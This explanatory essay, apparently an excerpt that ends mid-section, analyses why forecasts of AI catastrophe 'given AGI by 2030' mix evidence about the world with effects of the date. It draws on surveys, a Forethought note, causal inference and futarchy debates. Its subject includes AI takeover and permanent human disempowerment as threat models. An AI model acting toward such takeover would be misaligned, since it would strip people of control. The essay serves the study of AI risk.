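# What conditioning on early AGI arrival implies about the world that arrives with it

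## What "given AGI by 2030" asks, and what forecasters have answered

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches top human experts at nearly all cognitive work. Several companies are trying to build it, and people who study its dangers have long forecast when it will arrive and how likely it is to end in disaster. The same forecaster usually gives a higher risk of disaster "given AGI by 2030" than given AGI in 2045 or 2070.

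An early date leaves less time to prepare, which is one reason for the higher figure. But a world where AGI comes early probably also differs in other ways from one where it comes late. For example, AGI must have been fairly easy to build in the early case, and AI may keep improving quickly afterward. A single percentage combines the two reasons, and anyone deciding whether to slow AI development or how to prepare for an early arrival has to separate them.

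### The terms

The arrival date is the year someone first builds AGI. Forecasters use the term for different milestones, and the choice of milestone can change a forecast by years. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of AI experts, defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel separate dates for two milestones that people call AGI. He expected AI to take over all of AI research and development around 2030 or 2031, and to beat every human on the job around 2033.

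A person's timelines are the probabilities they assign to possible AGI arrival dates. In *Forecasting thread*, the forecaster Eli Lifland (2022) assigned 1% to dates before 2025, 8% to 2025–2030, 28% to the 2030s, 25% to 2040–2060, and 38% to later dates. "Short" timelines put most of the probability on early dates. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI, and a "fast" takeoff takes anywhere from months to about a year.

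Catastrophe here means an existential catastrophe caused by AI, either human extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, such as a lasting loss of human control. Some surveys cover only extinction, and their figures tend to be lower.

A forecast "given AGI by 2030" is a conditional probability, the probability of one thing supposing we have learned another. It is written P(C | T), where C is catastrophe and T is the fact about timing. Suppose a forecaster imagines 100 equally likely futures. AGI arrives before 2030 in 20 of them, and 8 of those 20 end in catastrophe. Another 16 catastrophes occur among the remaining 80 futures, so her overall risk is 24 in 100. Her risk given AGI before 2030 counts only the first 20 futures, so it is 8 in 20, or 40%. Her risk given no AGI before 2030 is 16 in 80, or 20%. A forecaster's date-dependence is how much her conditional risk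 changes as the assumed arrival date changes. This forecaster's is large, since her early figure is double her later one.

The 40% doesn't measure how likely early AGI is. Someone can think AGI before 2030 is very unlikely and still put the risk of catastrophe at 90% if it happens. The count also sorts futures without changing them. Her 20 early futures may share many features besides the date, and any of these could be the reason they are dangerous. So the interventional probability, which is the probability of catastrophe if somebody forced the early date from outside, may be quite different from 40%.

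### The 2022 thread

Lifland posted his thread on 14 September 2022 on the EA Forum and LessWrong, whose readers often discuss AI risk. He wrote that earlier surveys had covered the size of the risk and timelines, but that he knew of none that had covered how the risk varies with timelines. He asked five questions. For each, readers assumed that AGI arrived within a certain range of dates and gave the probability, from 1% to 99%, that an AI-caused existential catastrophe would follow, with no deadline. Their names appeared beside their answers.

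This was a quick, informal poll whose respondents selected themselves from a readership already worried about AI. Lifland didn't define AGI, and when a reader asked which definition he was using, nobody replied. The missing definition matters for the slope of the answers as well as their level, because a respondent who pictured AI that could do most office jobs was judging a different event from one who pictured a machine that outthinks everyone.

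Votes from both sites also went into a single poll, so some people voted twice. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* scenario project, said he had done so by accident. "Sharmake" and "Sharmake Farah" are almost certainly the same person. The medians below count each of them once and are shown beside the answers of four individuals.

| Assumed arrival of AGI | Respondents | Median risk | Kokotajlo | Greenblatt | Lifland | Pope |
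|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 38 | 86% | 95% | 73% | 65% | 7% |
| 2025 to 2030 | 40 | 72% | 90% | 53% | 60% | 6% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 41 | 65% | 75% | 41% | 55% | 5% |
| 2040 to 2060 | 39 | 45% | 50% | 30% | 50% | 4% |
| After 2060 | 40 | 31% to 34% | 50% | 28% | 45% | 4% |

The last median is a range because Sharmake made two entries for that band, 21% and 40%, and the median depends on which one counts.

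The decline also appears among the 35 people who gave a figure for all four bands from 2025 onwards, with medians of 74%, 60%, 45% and 34%, so it does not come from the fact that some people skipped some questions. Of the 37 people who answered both for 2025 to 2030 and for after 2060, 35 gave the later date a lower risk, and the median drop was 38 percentage points. The other two gave the later date a higher risk, one going from 18% to 45% and the other from 36% to 63%.

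The four individuals in the table show how differently people can hold the same general view. Kokotajlo's risk drops by 40 points between the 2025-to-2030 band and the last one, Greenblatt's by 25 and Lifland's by 15. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who has argued against high estimates of AI risk, moves by only 2. Percentage points are a poor measure near the ends of the scale, though, because someone who starts at 6% has very little room to fall. Odds, the chance of catastrophe divided by the chance of avoiding it, give a fairer comparison. Kokotajlo's odds go from nine to one down to even, a ninefold drop. Greenblatt's fall about threefold. Lifland's fall by a factor of 1.8 and Pope's by about 1.5, which makes these two nearly alike in date-dependence despite their enormous disagreement about the danger. (Pope's factor is rough, since it rests on whole-number answers of 6 and 4.)

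Forecasters' estimates differed more from one another than they changed with the arrival date. For arrival between 2025 and 2030, they ranged from 3% to 99%, so the median is a poor guide to how dangerous early AGI would be. The change in each forecaster's estimate with the arrival date is more informative, because nearly all the estimates moved in the same direction, even though the forecasters agreed on little else.

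Lifland also multiplied each of his five conditional risk figures by the probability he gave to its band. The products added up to 50.45%, close to his stated overall risk of 50%. He put the risk at 60% for the 2025-to-2030 band but gave that band only an 8% probability, so it contributed 4.8 percentage points to the total. Most of his overall risk estimate in 2022 came from later decades, even though the conditional risk he gave for each of those bands was lower.

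These answers are now dated. Lifland posted the thread eleven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the first band has since ended without AGI. Conditioning on the second band also means something different now. In 2022 Lifland gave AGI before 2030 a 9% chance, so supposing it meant supposing a surprise, which can change many other beliefs. The same supposition is much less surprising to someone who now thinks arrival by 2030 is about as likely as not, so it gives them less reason to change their other beliefs. This is because the overall risk is an average of the conditional risks, weighted by the probability of each band, so the more probable a band is, the closer its conditional risk must be to the overall risk.

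### Other panels, other levels

Within a month of Lifland's post, the question also appeared on Metaculus, a website that combines its members' forecasts. Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on...* (2022) gives a risk of 50% if AGI arrives in 2025 to 2029, 28% for the 2030s, 16% for 2040 to 2059 and 15% for 2060 to 2099. These figures are well below those in Lifland's thread, but they fall more steeply, by more than two thirds, while the thread's median roughly halves. Kokotajlo announced the Metaculus question in the thread, so some people may have answered both. The agreement that later arrival means lower risk is therefore some evidence, but weaker than if the two polls were independent.

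Different forecasters answering different questions have given much lower probabilities. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024), also on Metaculus, drew 142 forecasters, whose aggregate estimate was 2%. Much of the gap between this and 50% comes from the wording. The question counts only extinction within five years, so it excludes slower disasters and a permanent loss of control that leaves survivors. Scoring may lower the figure further, since forecasters can't be rewarded for correctly predicting human extinction.

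The Forecasting Research Institute ran a more careful exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters, who have strong records on short-range political and economic questions, and 89 experts argued in teams and wrote out their reasons. A survey after the tournament asked for the risk of human extinction by 2100, assuming AGI by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or that changes the world as profoundly as such AI would. Hadshar and the institute report a median of 1% for the superforecasters, up from 0.225% without the assumption. The experts' median was 6%, up from 2%, though only about two dozen of them answered.

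The unconditional figure includes futures in which AGI never arrives, or arrives too late to kill anyone by 2100, and the condition removes most of them. That alone could produce the whole of those rises, even if every forecaster thought AGI in 2030 exactly as dangerous as AGI in 2065. To measure how risk depends on the arrival date, a survey has to compare one arrival date with another, as Lifland's did. The deadline for the catastrophe also matters. In the tournament's follow-up, the superforecasters' median tripled to 3% when the deadline moved from 2100 to 2200.

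The thread's 45% for mid-century arrival and the experts' 6% differ partly because extinction is a narrower outcome than existential catastrophe and partly because different people answered, though nobody can say exactly how much each contributes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much the choice of people can matter. The study surveyed the audience at a Harvard event, using a question adapted from a 2023 survey of AI researchers about the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The 1,321 researchers in the original survey gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Before the event began, the audience gave a median in the 40-to-60% bracket and a mean of 50.5%. The wording and answer format had changed slightly and two years had passed, but people who attend an event on AI risk are a self-selected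 group, as are the readers of a thread on the subject.

The panels' expertise doesn't settle which one to believe. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists selection effects and strong sensitivity to phrasing among the weaknesses of expert surveys. It considers the most serious problem to be that the experts, though they know AI systems well, have no track record of predicting AGI against which to calibrate their forecasts. Superforecasters also lack a track record for predictions this far ahead, as do forum readers.

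### What people say in 2026

A newer survey comes from the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on extinction-level risks. Its organisers surveyed attendees in February 2026, and 59 agreed to make their answers public. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 at 25%, and the mean was 34%. AGI here meant a system able to automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, including physical jobs. The median respondent gave 2033 as the year by which AGI had a 50% chance of existing. About 22% thought AGI was at least as likely as not by 2030, and 73% thought so by 2035. Several wrote that including physical jobs had made their dates later, in one case by one to three years.

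The survey's sample is biased in the same way as the thread's. People attend such a summit because they already think the risk is serious, and one critic objected that the guests came mostly from the same intellectual circle.

Survey respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give a higher risk, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), with differences in timelines accounting for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. This correlation compares different people, each of whom gave one overall risk and one set of dates, whereas Lifland asked how one person's risk estimate changes with the date AGI arrives. The correlation could exist even if every respondent thought the date irrelevant to the danger, as long as people persuaded by arguments for early AGI also tended to be persuaded by arguments for high risk. Or every respondent's estimate could depend steeply on the date, as Kokotajlo's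 does, with disagreement about the general level of risk obscuring the pattern. The 2022 answers remain more informative about how risk estimates change with the arrival date.

### The Forethought note

Forecasters can also describe the world that goes with each arrival date, instead of attaching one number to each. William MacAskill and Mia Taylor did this in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very capable AI. They wanted to work out which arrival dates people should direct their efforts towards. They call the note rough and say they have limited confidence in its conclusions.

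Their milestone is fully automated AI research and development, the point at which AI can do all the work of improving AI. Greenblatt told Patel that he would expect AI to beat all humans on the job probably within a year of that point, a shorter gap than his two separate dates suggest. A date in the note therefore implies a slightly later date for AGI in the strict sense. MacAskill and Taylor consider three cases.

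In the first scenario, the milestone comes by the end of 2027, and one of the current leading American companies very probably builds the decisive system. Capabilities then climb rapidly, driven mostly by improvements in software. The surrounding world looks much as it did when the scenario was written. Governments and industries other than software have made only limited use of AI, the US government has made no major investment in safety research, and no binding international agreement exists. People working on safety have money but too little time to spend most of it well. They also have only a short period to use controlled human-level AI on the problem before something far stronger appears.

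If the milestone comes by the end of 2035, it is still more likely to happen in the United States than in China, but China has a substantial chance of leading, especially if it can make its own advanced chips. Other firms or a government project may have overtaken today's leading companies. Present methods may have hit their limits and caused a brief "AI winter" (a slump in progress and investment), or progress may have continued at a slower pace. Either way, institutions will have had about a decade of experience with AI at least as capable as today's, which may have changed public debate, scientific research and the risk of engineered disease. Progress after the milestone will probably be slower than in the 2027 case.

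By the end of 2045, the two countries are about equally likely to be ahead. AI has long been part of ordinary economic life. The safety community has had twenty more years to learn and gather resources, although good uses for the money may be scarce if the field is crowded or the important work has moved to China. Takeoff is probably slower again, and the period with human-level AI may be long enough to get a great deal of useful work out of it.

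MacAskill and Taylor put no percentage on the risk of AI takeover in any of the three cases, but they judge that overall risk is "quite likely" lower on longer timelines. They see one serious consideration on the other side, that the present way of building AI may be unusually safe, but do not think it outweighs the rest. Their view agrees in direction with the 2022 thread and with Metaculus. It is the informed judgement of two people about a different milestone, and is useful mainly because they describe what they were picturing.

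They pictured a whole world at each date. Eighteen extra years would by themselves cause only some of the differences between the 2027 and 2045 cases, such as more research and more experienced institutions. MacAskill and Taylor expect a slower takeoff in the 2045 case partly because AI that is harder to improve would both arrive later and advance more gradually afterwards. In that case, the difficulty causes the late date, and delaying AI until 2045 in a world where it was easy to improve would not make it harder to improve.

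At least one respondent in 2022 reasoned this way. Kokotajlo remarked that his figures for the later bands were higher than he had expected, since he had previously said that things would probably be all right if certain colleagues with longer timelines were correct. He explained that supposing AGI arrives in 2042 is not the same as supposing those colleagues were correct. In some odd futures that fit the date, a frightening accident in 2025 leads to a successful ban, and North Korea builds AGI fifteen years later. By then AI would be cheap to build and a lot of idle computing power could be used at once, so he expected a faster takeoff and more danger than in a world where AGI had simply been difficult to build.

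The thread's median risk estimate falls from 72% for arrival in 2025 to 2030 to 45% for arrival in 2040 to 2060. Lifland didn't ask respondents how much of that 27-point drop they credited to the additional time, and their answers are compatible with all of it or none. If it was all of it, delaying AGI by fifteen or twenty years would remove more than a third of the risk. If it was none, the same delay would leave the risk at 72%, because the world would still be one in which AGI had been easy to build.

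## Learning that AGI came early versus making it come early

A forecaster who learns that AGI arrived in 2029 can also conclude that it was fairly easy to build and that nobody managed to stop it. Her conditional probability of catastrophe, P(C | T), reflects both conclusions because it is calculated only over futures in which AGI comes early.

To calculate the interventional probability, P(C | do(T)), she starts with every future she thought possible, including those in which AGI would have come late, and supposes that something from outside forces an early date on all of them. Earlier events stay the same, and the consequences of the early date follow. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the "do" notation to distinguish this probability from the conditional probability, P(C | T).

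Learning that AGI came early and making it come early imply the same risk of catastrophe if nothing influences both the arrival date and the catastrophe, and if the catastrophe doesn't influence the date. *Prediction market does not imply causation* (Dynomight, 2022) gives these two conditions for any action and any outcome. The second condition holds here, because a catastrophe can't change the arrival date of the AI that caused it. But the first may fail, because people may see danger coming and slow down. The warning signs would then influence both the date and the risk, and late arrival would be evidence that AI looked dangerous.

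### Two worlds with the same risk at every date

Scaling means making AI more capable by training larger models on more data with more computing power. Suppose scaling is equally likely to be easy or hard, and AGI comes early in 80% of easy worlds and 20% of hard ones. Suppose also that easy worlds are more dangerous, perhaps because AI keeps improving quickly after AGI. The risk of catastrophe is 40% in an easy world and 10% in a hard one, regardless of when AGI arrives. With these invented numbers, 100 equally likely futures divide as follows.

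| | AGI comes early | AGI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling is easy | 40 futures, 16 catastrophes | 10 futures, 4 catastrophes |
| Scaling is hard | 10 futures, 1 catastrophe | 40 futures, 4 catastrophes |
| Both together | 50 futures, 17 catastrophes | 50 futures, 8 catastrophes |

So P(C | early) is 17 in 50, or 34%, and P(C | late) is 8 in 50, or 16%. A forecaster with these beliefs would be right to say in a survey that early AGI is more than twice as dangerous as late AGI.

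Now suppose someone forces AGI to come early in all 100 futures. Scaling is still easy in 50 of them, which produce 20 catastrophes, and hard in the other 50, which produce 5, so the risk is 25%. Forcing AGI to come late in all 100 gives the same result. Changing the date therefore doesn't change the risk, even though the date is a good predictor of catastrophe.

The calculations differ only in how they weight the two kinds of world:

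P(C | early) = P(C | early, easy) × P(easy | early) + P(C | early, hard) × P(hard | early) = 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.34

P(C | do(early)) = P(C | early, easy) × P(easy) + P(C | early, hard) × P(hard) = 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.25

Learning that AGI came early raises the probability of an easy world from 50% to 80%, but making it come early leaves that probability at 50%, because speeding up development doesn't change whether scaling is easy.

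Risk is 30 percentage points higher in easy worlds than in hard ones, and an easy world is 60 points more likely given early AGI than given late AGI. The gap between the two conditional risks is therefore 0.3 × 0.6, or 18 points. If the date were weaker evidence, with AGI arriving early in 60% of easy worlds and 40% of hard ones, the gap would shrink to 6 points. If easy worlds were the safer ones, the sign would flip, and forecasters would correctly report a lower risk for early AGI.

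Suppose AGI has already come early, and someone asks whether a delay would have helped. She knows she is in one of the 50 early futures, 40 of which are easy worlds. Delaying AGI in those 50 futures would still have left 17 catastrophes, or 34%. The 16% figure is for a different set of futures, most of which were safer from the start.

Anders_H's *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015) gives an older example of the same problem. American voters want to know whether electing Hillary Clinton or Jeb Bush would make a North Korean nuclear attack more likely. The post lists seven equally likely states of the world. Kim Jong-un stays in power in four of them, and North Korea attacks in two of those four, whoever wins the election. But Clinton happens to win in two of the four states where Kim stays in power and in only one of the three where he falls. The probability of an attack is therefore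 1/3 given a Clinton victory and 1/4 given a Bush victory, while the interventional probability is 2/7 for both. A voter who relied on the conditional probabilities would choose Bush, even though the election result doesn't affect the risk of an attack.

### Common causes, effects of the date, and races

In the two-world example, easy scaling is a common cause, since it influences both the date and the risk. Lost research time is an effect of the date. If AGI comes in 2029 instead of 2040, safety researchers have eleven fewer years to work, whatever made AGI come early. A forecaster should therefore include that loss in both the conditional and the interventional probability, but include the evidence about scaling only in the conditional one.

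Some conditions are both a cause and an effect of AGI arriving early. For example, a race between companies or countries speeds up AGI, because each competitor spends more and waits less. It also raises the risk, because a competitor who stops to test may lose. The race is therefore a common cause of early arrival and higher risk. But early arrival also leaves less time to negotiate an end to the race, so whether a race is still under way when AGI arrives depends partly on the date.

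Suppose developers are racing today in 50 of 100 futures. AGI comes early in 80% of the racing futures and in 20% of the rest. Early arrival leaves no time to end a race, while late arrival leaves enough time to end half of them. Of the 50 futures where AGI comes early, 40 (80%) still have a race at arrival. Of the 50 where it comes late, 10 started with a race and 5 (10%) still have one at arrival. If we instead made AGI come early in all 100 futures, 50% would have a race at arrival, compared with 25% if we made it come late in all of them. So lost time accounts for 25 points of the original 70-point gap, and the other 45 arise because races bring AGI forward.

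This makes it hard to correct a forecast by holding things constant. Dynomight warns that doing so requires holding constant everything upstream of both the action and the outcome, and nothing downstream. If a survey asked for the risk "given early AGI and easy scaling", the answer would no longer reflect what early arrival implies about scaling. If it asked for the risk "given early AGI and no treaty", the answer could leave out part of the harm that early arrival causes, because the lack of time may be why there is no treaty. To account for a race, the survey would have to specify that developers are racing today, but not whether they are still racing when AGI arrives.

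### Two kinds of "if"

Philosophers found the same difference in ordinary English conditionals. Ernest Adams published the best-known pair of examples in 1970. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, since somebody shot him. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is a much bolder claim, because it requires that a second assassin was waiting nearby.

The Oswald sentence with "didn't" is an indicative conditional. To judge it, we add the supposition to what we already believe and adjust the rest as little as we can. We have overwhelming evidence that Kennedy was shot, so we keep that belief and infer that someone else shot him. The sentence with "hadn't" is a counterfactual. To judge it, we go back to just before the shooting, change what Oswald does, and work out what would have followed. Kennedy's death depended on Oswald's shot, so we no longer take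 it for granted.

In the two-world example, the indicative conditional "if AGI came early, scaling was probably easy" is sound. But "if someone had forced AGI to come early, scaling would probably have been easy" is false, or at least forcing it would make easy scaling no more likely than it already was. English marks this distinction less clearly in statements about the future. "If AGI arrives by 2030, the risk is 40%" could mean that the speaker would put the risk at 40% if she learned that AGI had arrived by then, or that she thinks making it arrive by then would bring the risk to 40%. A forecaster may not notice which of these two questions she is answering.

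David Lewis examined a further complication with counterfactuals in "Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow" (1979). Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask for help so soon after a quarrel. So if he did ask, there must have been no quarrel, and Jack would help him. This second line of thought is a backtracking counterfactual, which goes from an event back to what must have come before it, and then forward to a different result.

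Lewis thought that people can reason like this when the context invites it, but that we normally keep the past as it was until shortly before the supposed event, and let a small departure from what actually happened cause it. The quarrel still happened, so when Jim asks, Jack refuses. The "do" in P(C | do(T)) works in much the same way, since it sets the date without changing the facts that would ordinarily have determined it.

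Forecasters asked what the world would look like given AGI by 2030 are supposed to reason back to what would have caused it to arrive by then. Kokotajlo reasoned this way in Lifland's thread when he asked what could have held AGI back until 2042. It is a mistake to use an answer reached this way to predict what delaying AGI would achieve.

Lewis's usual method also fits Jim better than it fits AGI. A tiny change in Jim's brain could make him ask for help, but bringing AGI forward from 2045 to 2030 would take years of different research or spending. The effect on the risk could depend on how that was done.

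None of this depends on a particular theory of choice. Price (2011) describes two principles of choice that seem to conflict in Newcomb's problem, one sensitive to causes and the other only to evidence. You can take just a closed box, or take both it and a second box that holds a thousand dollars. A very accurate predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that you would leave the second box. Whatever the closed box holds, taking both gets you a thousand dollars more than taking it alone, but nearly everyone who takes both finds the closed box empty. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, while evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends taking only the closed one.

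A follower of EDT who is deciding whether to delay AGI should use an estimate of 25% rather than 16%, unless her decision is itself a clue to how hard scaling is. If she delayed AGI, she would know why it was late, so she would still think easy and hard worlds equally likely. A commenter on *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* makes the general point that EDT and causal decision theory agree about everyday decisions and differ only in cases like Newcomb's, but conditional forecasts can go wrong in everyday decisions too.

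### The dispute over conditional markets

Prediction markets have the same problem, and people have argued about it for years because some want to use these markets to govern. In a conditional market, traders bet on an outcome, and everyone gets their money back unless a stated condition comes true. Dynomight, a pseudonymous blogger, gives a real example from 2022. The price for a nuclear weapon being launched in combat that year was 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and the implied price if it didn't was 5.4%. A no-fly zone could have raised the risk by bringing NATO and Russian planes into combat. But declaring one would also have shown that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had thought and might do other dangerous things. The prices don't show how much of the difference came from each effect.

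Putting the condition well before the outcome helps only partly. Dynomight imagines traders betting on a company's share price in two years, depending on whether its board fires the chief executive next month. A later fall in the price can't cause an earlier firing. But suppose a billionaire who hates the executive has just bought the company and is rumoured to be planning to ruin it out of spite. A firing would suggest that the rumours were true, so traders would expect a lower price even if the executive was terrible. AGI forecasts have the same weakness, since something that happens before AGI arrives could affect both its arrival date and the chance of a later catastrophe.

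The economist Robin Hanson proposed "futarchy", in which voters decide what they value and conditional markets choose the policies. To show what could go wrong, Dynomight devised a test with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads (59% likely) or always lands tails (41% likely), and traders learn which a day before the markets close. The organiser then flips whichever coin has the higher price, pays a dollar per contract if it lands heads, and refunds all bets on the other coin.

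Coin A is slightly more likely to land heads, but a trader has good reason to pay more for coin B. If B turns out to be the tails coin, its price collapses, nobody flips it, and she gets her money back. Bolton Bailey set up this market on Manifold, a play-money betting site. Traders soon pushed coin B to 90%, according to the site's newsletter in *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*.

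Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agrees that such prices would mislead anyone who took them at face value. He says this happens because traders set a price before new information arrives, and the decision then depends on that information. To avoid this, he would have decision-makers announce decisions just before making them, and let people who share their information trade in the market. If the time of the decision is uncertain, he would hold a new market at each possible moment, with waiting as one of the options. The Manifold newsletter also describes the coin test as contrived, and compares it to gerrymandering, which republics have to guard against but which doesn't show that they can't work.

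Hanson's defence doesn't help much with AGI, though it may work for a board or a legislature. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he writes that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision uses information that the prices lack. Nobody decides AGI's arrival date the way a board decides to fire someone. The date depends partly on how hard AGI is to build, which forecasters don't know and no insider can reveal by trading. By Hanson's own test, the Metaculus figures of 50% for AGI in the late 2020s and 16% for mid-century are no guide to what a delay would do.

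Randomising would solve the problem in principle. Dynomight suggests rolling a twenty-sided die. If it lands on 1 to 19, traders get their money back and the decision-maker does as she likes. If it lands on 20, the bets stand and she decides by tossing a coin, so the traders are betting on what each option would cause. *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* proposes randomising only 0.1% of the time, with prize money a thousand times larger so that traders still have a reason to take part. Hanson suggests a more limited version, in which a government randomly rejects about 5% of the policies it would otherwise have adopted, though he says this corrects only the estimate for rejecting a policy.

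Commenters on *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* found two limits to randomising. It works only for people who agree to it, so a person worried that Apple will sue him can't make Apple toss a coin. It also works only for things someone can simply choose to do. An author can randomise whether she tries to write the most popular Narnia fan fiction, but not whether she succeeds. Similarly, a company could randomise whether it begins a large training run, but nobody can randomise whether AGI arrives in 2030.

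*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* (2026) argues that even randomising some decisions doesn't rescue futarchy. Its main example is a proposed half-billion-dollar bronze bull in Times Square, which would make the country slightly poorer. Traders may think that a market would approve such a waste only if the economy was strong. They would then expect more prosperity if the statue is built, so the market would approve it. Randomising 5% of decisions would weaken this link by only 5%. If bets paid out only on randomised decisions, a company that wanted a contract could push up its own price cheaply. In one example, the company would win the contract 79.2% of the time and risk its money 0.5% of the time.

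That argument applies to markets whose prices determine the decision. No forecast of AI risk determines the arrival date that way, so the simpler objection about common causes matters more.

The remaining option is to ask about the common causes directly. Anders_H considers holding separate markets for the futures in which Kim survives and those in which he falls, then combining the answers using the ordinary probability of each, but concludes that this isn't feasible. A survey on AGI could similarly ask for the risk at each date if scaling was easy and again if it was hard. Someone who believed the two-world example would answer 40% for both dates in the easy case and 10% for both in the hard case, which would show that she thought the date had no effect of its own. But two of the problems that Anders_H lists for markets would also apply to the survey. The number of questions multiplies,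 with ten yes-or-no common causes giving 1,024 combinations for every date, and forecasters may disagree about what the common causes are.

### What Kokotajlo told Christiano

In June 2022, three months before Lifland's thread, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano published *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a response to a famously pessimistic essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano accepts that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and permanently disempowering humanity, but disputes much of the rest. Kokotajlo commented that his view was roughly what Christiano would think if he had much shorter timelines. Christiano asked which of his disagreements with Yudkowsky should change as a result. Christiano put the chance of a "singularity" at about 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. He meant an enormous transformation of the world, with the economy perhaps doubling every year or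 two. That is a later milestone than AGI.

Kokotajlo replied that most of the disagreements wouldn't change. But he argued that if Christiano gave a singularity by 2030 a 50% chance instead of 15%, Christiano should revise several other expectations and end up with a significantly higher probability of doom. Kokotajlo didn't separate what an early date would reveal from what it would cause. The table does so for each item on his list.

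| Kokotajlo's item | What an early date reveals | What an early date causes | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster takeoff | AI is easy to improve, both before and after AGI | Little directly | Mostly revealed |
| Less competent governments and societies | Nobody was competent enough to slow AI down | Officials have less time to learn about AI | Both |
| A takeoff confined to one place or one developer | Progress is fast enough to turn a small lead into a large one | Rivals have less time to catch up | Both |
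| Less effective coordination and policy | Any attempts to slow AI down failed | There is less time to negotiate and pass laws | Both |
| Less progress on interpretability and alignment | Little, unless alignment is hard for the same reason AGI is easy | Researchers have fewer years to work | Mostly caused |
| Fewer useful warning shots | AI may have passed quickly through the stage where it causes small disasters, or no disaster was bad enough to stop it | There are fewer years in which accidents can happen | Both |

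Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside an AI model, and a warning shot is a smaller disaster that leads people to take the danger seriously. The table omits the higher probability of doom because it follows from the other items. Even the clearest entries are judgements, and someone could reasonably move one or two of them. Still, only the alignment research item is mostly about lost time, and only the takeoff item is mostly about what kind of world it is. An estimate based on the whole list would therefore combine the two, and nobody could tell from the final number how much each contributed.

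Kokotajlo's description of what he took to be Christiano's median future shows the same mixture. In 2035, humans are still in control and run huge bureaucracies of cheap, clever AI systems that lack a few crucial skills, such as long-term planning. Minor disasters have alarmed the public, policymakers understand the arguments about AI risk, and there are probably treaties. Alignment research has had thirteen more years, and the field has ten times as many brilliant, experienced researchers. A singularity is still at least five years away. Kokotajlo gave this future a better than even chance of turning out well, but he didn't expect it to happen.

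The thirteen years of research come from the later date, so a successful delay might provide them. The later date doesn't explain why AI in this future lacks some skills. Those last few abilities are hard to build, so AI can transform the economy for years without being able to take over. A government that delayed AGI in a world where they were easy to build would gain time, but the period of useful and fairly harmless AI might still be short.

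Another commenter, who put a singularity by 2030 at 50 to 55%, agreed with the direction of most of Kokotajlo's changes but thought several were too large. The commenter expected governments to respond harder as the danger grew, the public to take notice once AI was automating a lot of work, and most of the value of alignment research to come very near the singularity, whenever it happened. If the last point is right, losing ten years beforehand matters less than it seems, because those early years would have produced little. Nearly all of this disagreement is about the column of effects.

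Kokotajlo's question also differs slightly from the survey question. He supposed that Christiano raised the chance of an early date to 50%, but someone at 50% hasn't learned that the date will be early. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 34% if AGI comes early and 16% if it comes late. If she gives early arrival a 15% chance, her overall risk is 18.7%. If she raises that chance to 50%, her overall risk rises to 25%. It reaches 34% only if she becomes certain that AGI will come early.

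That calculation assumes that her reason for raising the chance of early AGI doesn't change the 34% and the 16%, but it may. In the original two-world example, early AGI has a 50% chance and the overall risk is 25%. If she learns that scaling is easy, the chance of early AGI rises to 80% and the risk to 40%. If she instead learns that governments will spend enough to make AGI come early in 80% of worlds of both kinds, the chance of early AGI also rises to 80%, but the risk stays at 25%.

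## Preparation time, and what it would take to change it alone

Slower progress in alignment research was the item on Kokotajlo's list that depended most clearly on lost time. Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Besides finishing that research, people hope to have trained staff, working institutions, laws, and some experience of living with weaker AI before AGI arrives.

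### What the years can buy

Much of this work takes years to have an effect. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord lists activities that can be very valuable, but only after several years, such as founding a research field, finishing a PhD, doing foundational research or rising through the ranks of a government. When he met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to start a field called "AI governance", a term Ord didn't understand. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want to hire them. Ord estimates that even a book takes about five years from first plan to real influence.

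Five extra years therefore don't help every kind of preparation equally. They may be plenty of time to pass a law but too little to build a field from nothing. People also have to know they have the time. A research group that expects AGI in three years won't start a ten-year programme. If AGI then takes ten years, the group may have spent them on successive three-year projects.

Early safety research can also turn out to be about the wrong kind of AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that safety research on current machine learning is more likely to be relevant if AI arrives soon. If AI arrives late and works differently, some of the earlier research will be useless, so counting the years overstates how much useful preparation was done.

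### Calendar years and years with something like AGI

In 2016 nobody could test a safety technique on large language models, because none existed. A year of safety work is probably more useful once researchers have systems that closely resemble the one they are worried about.

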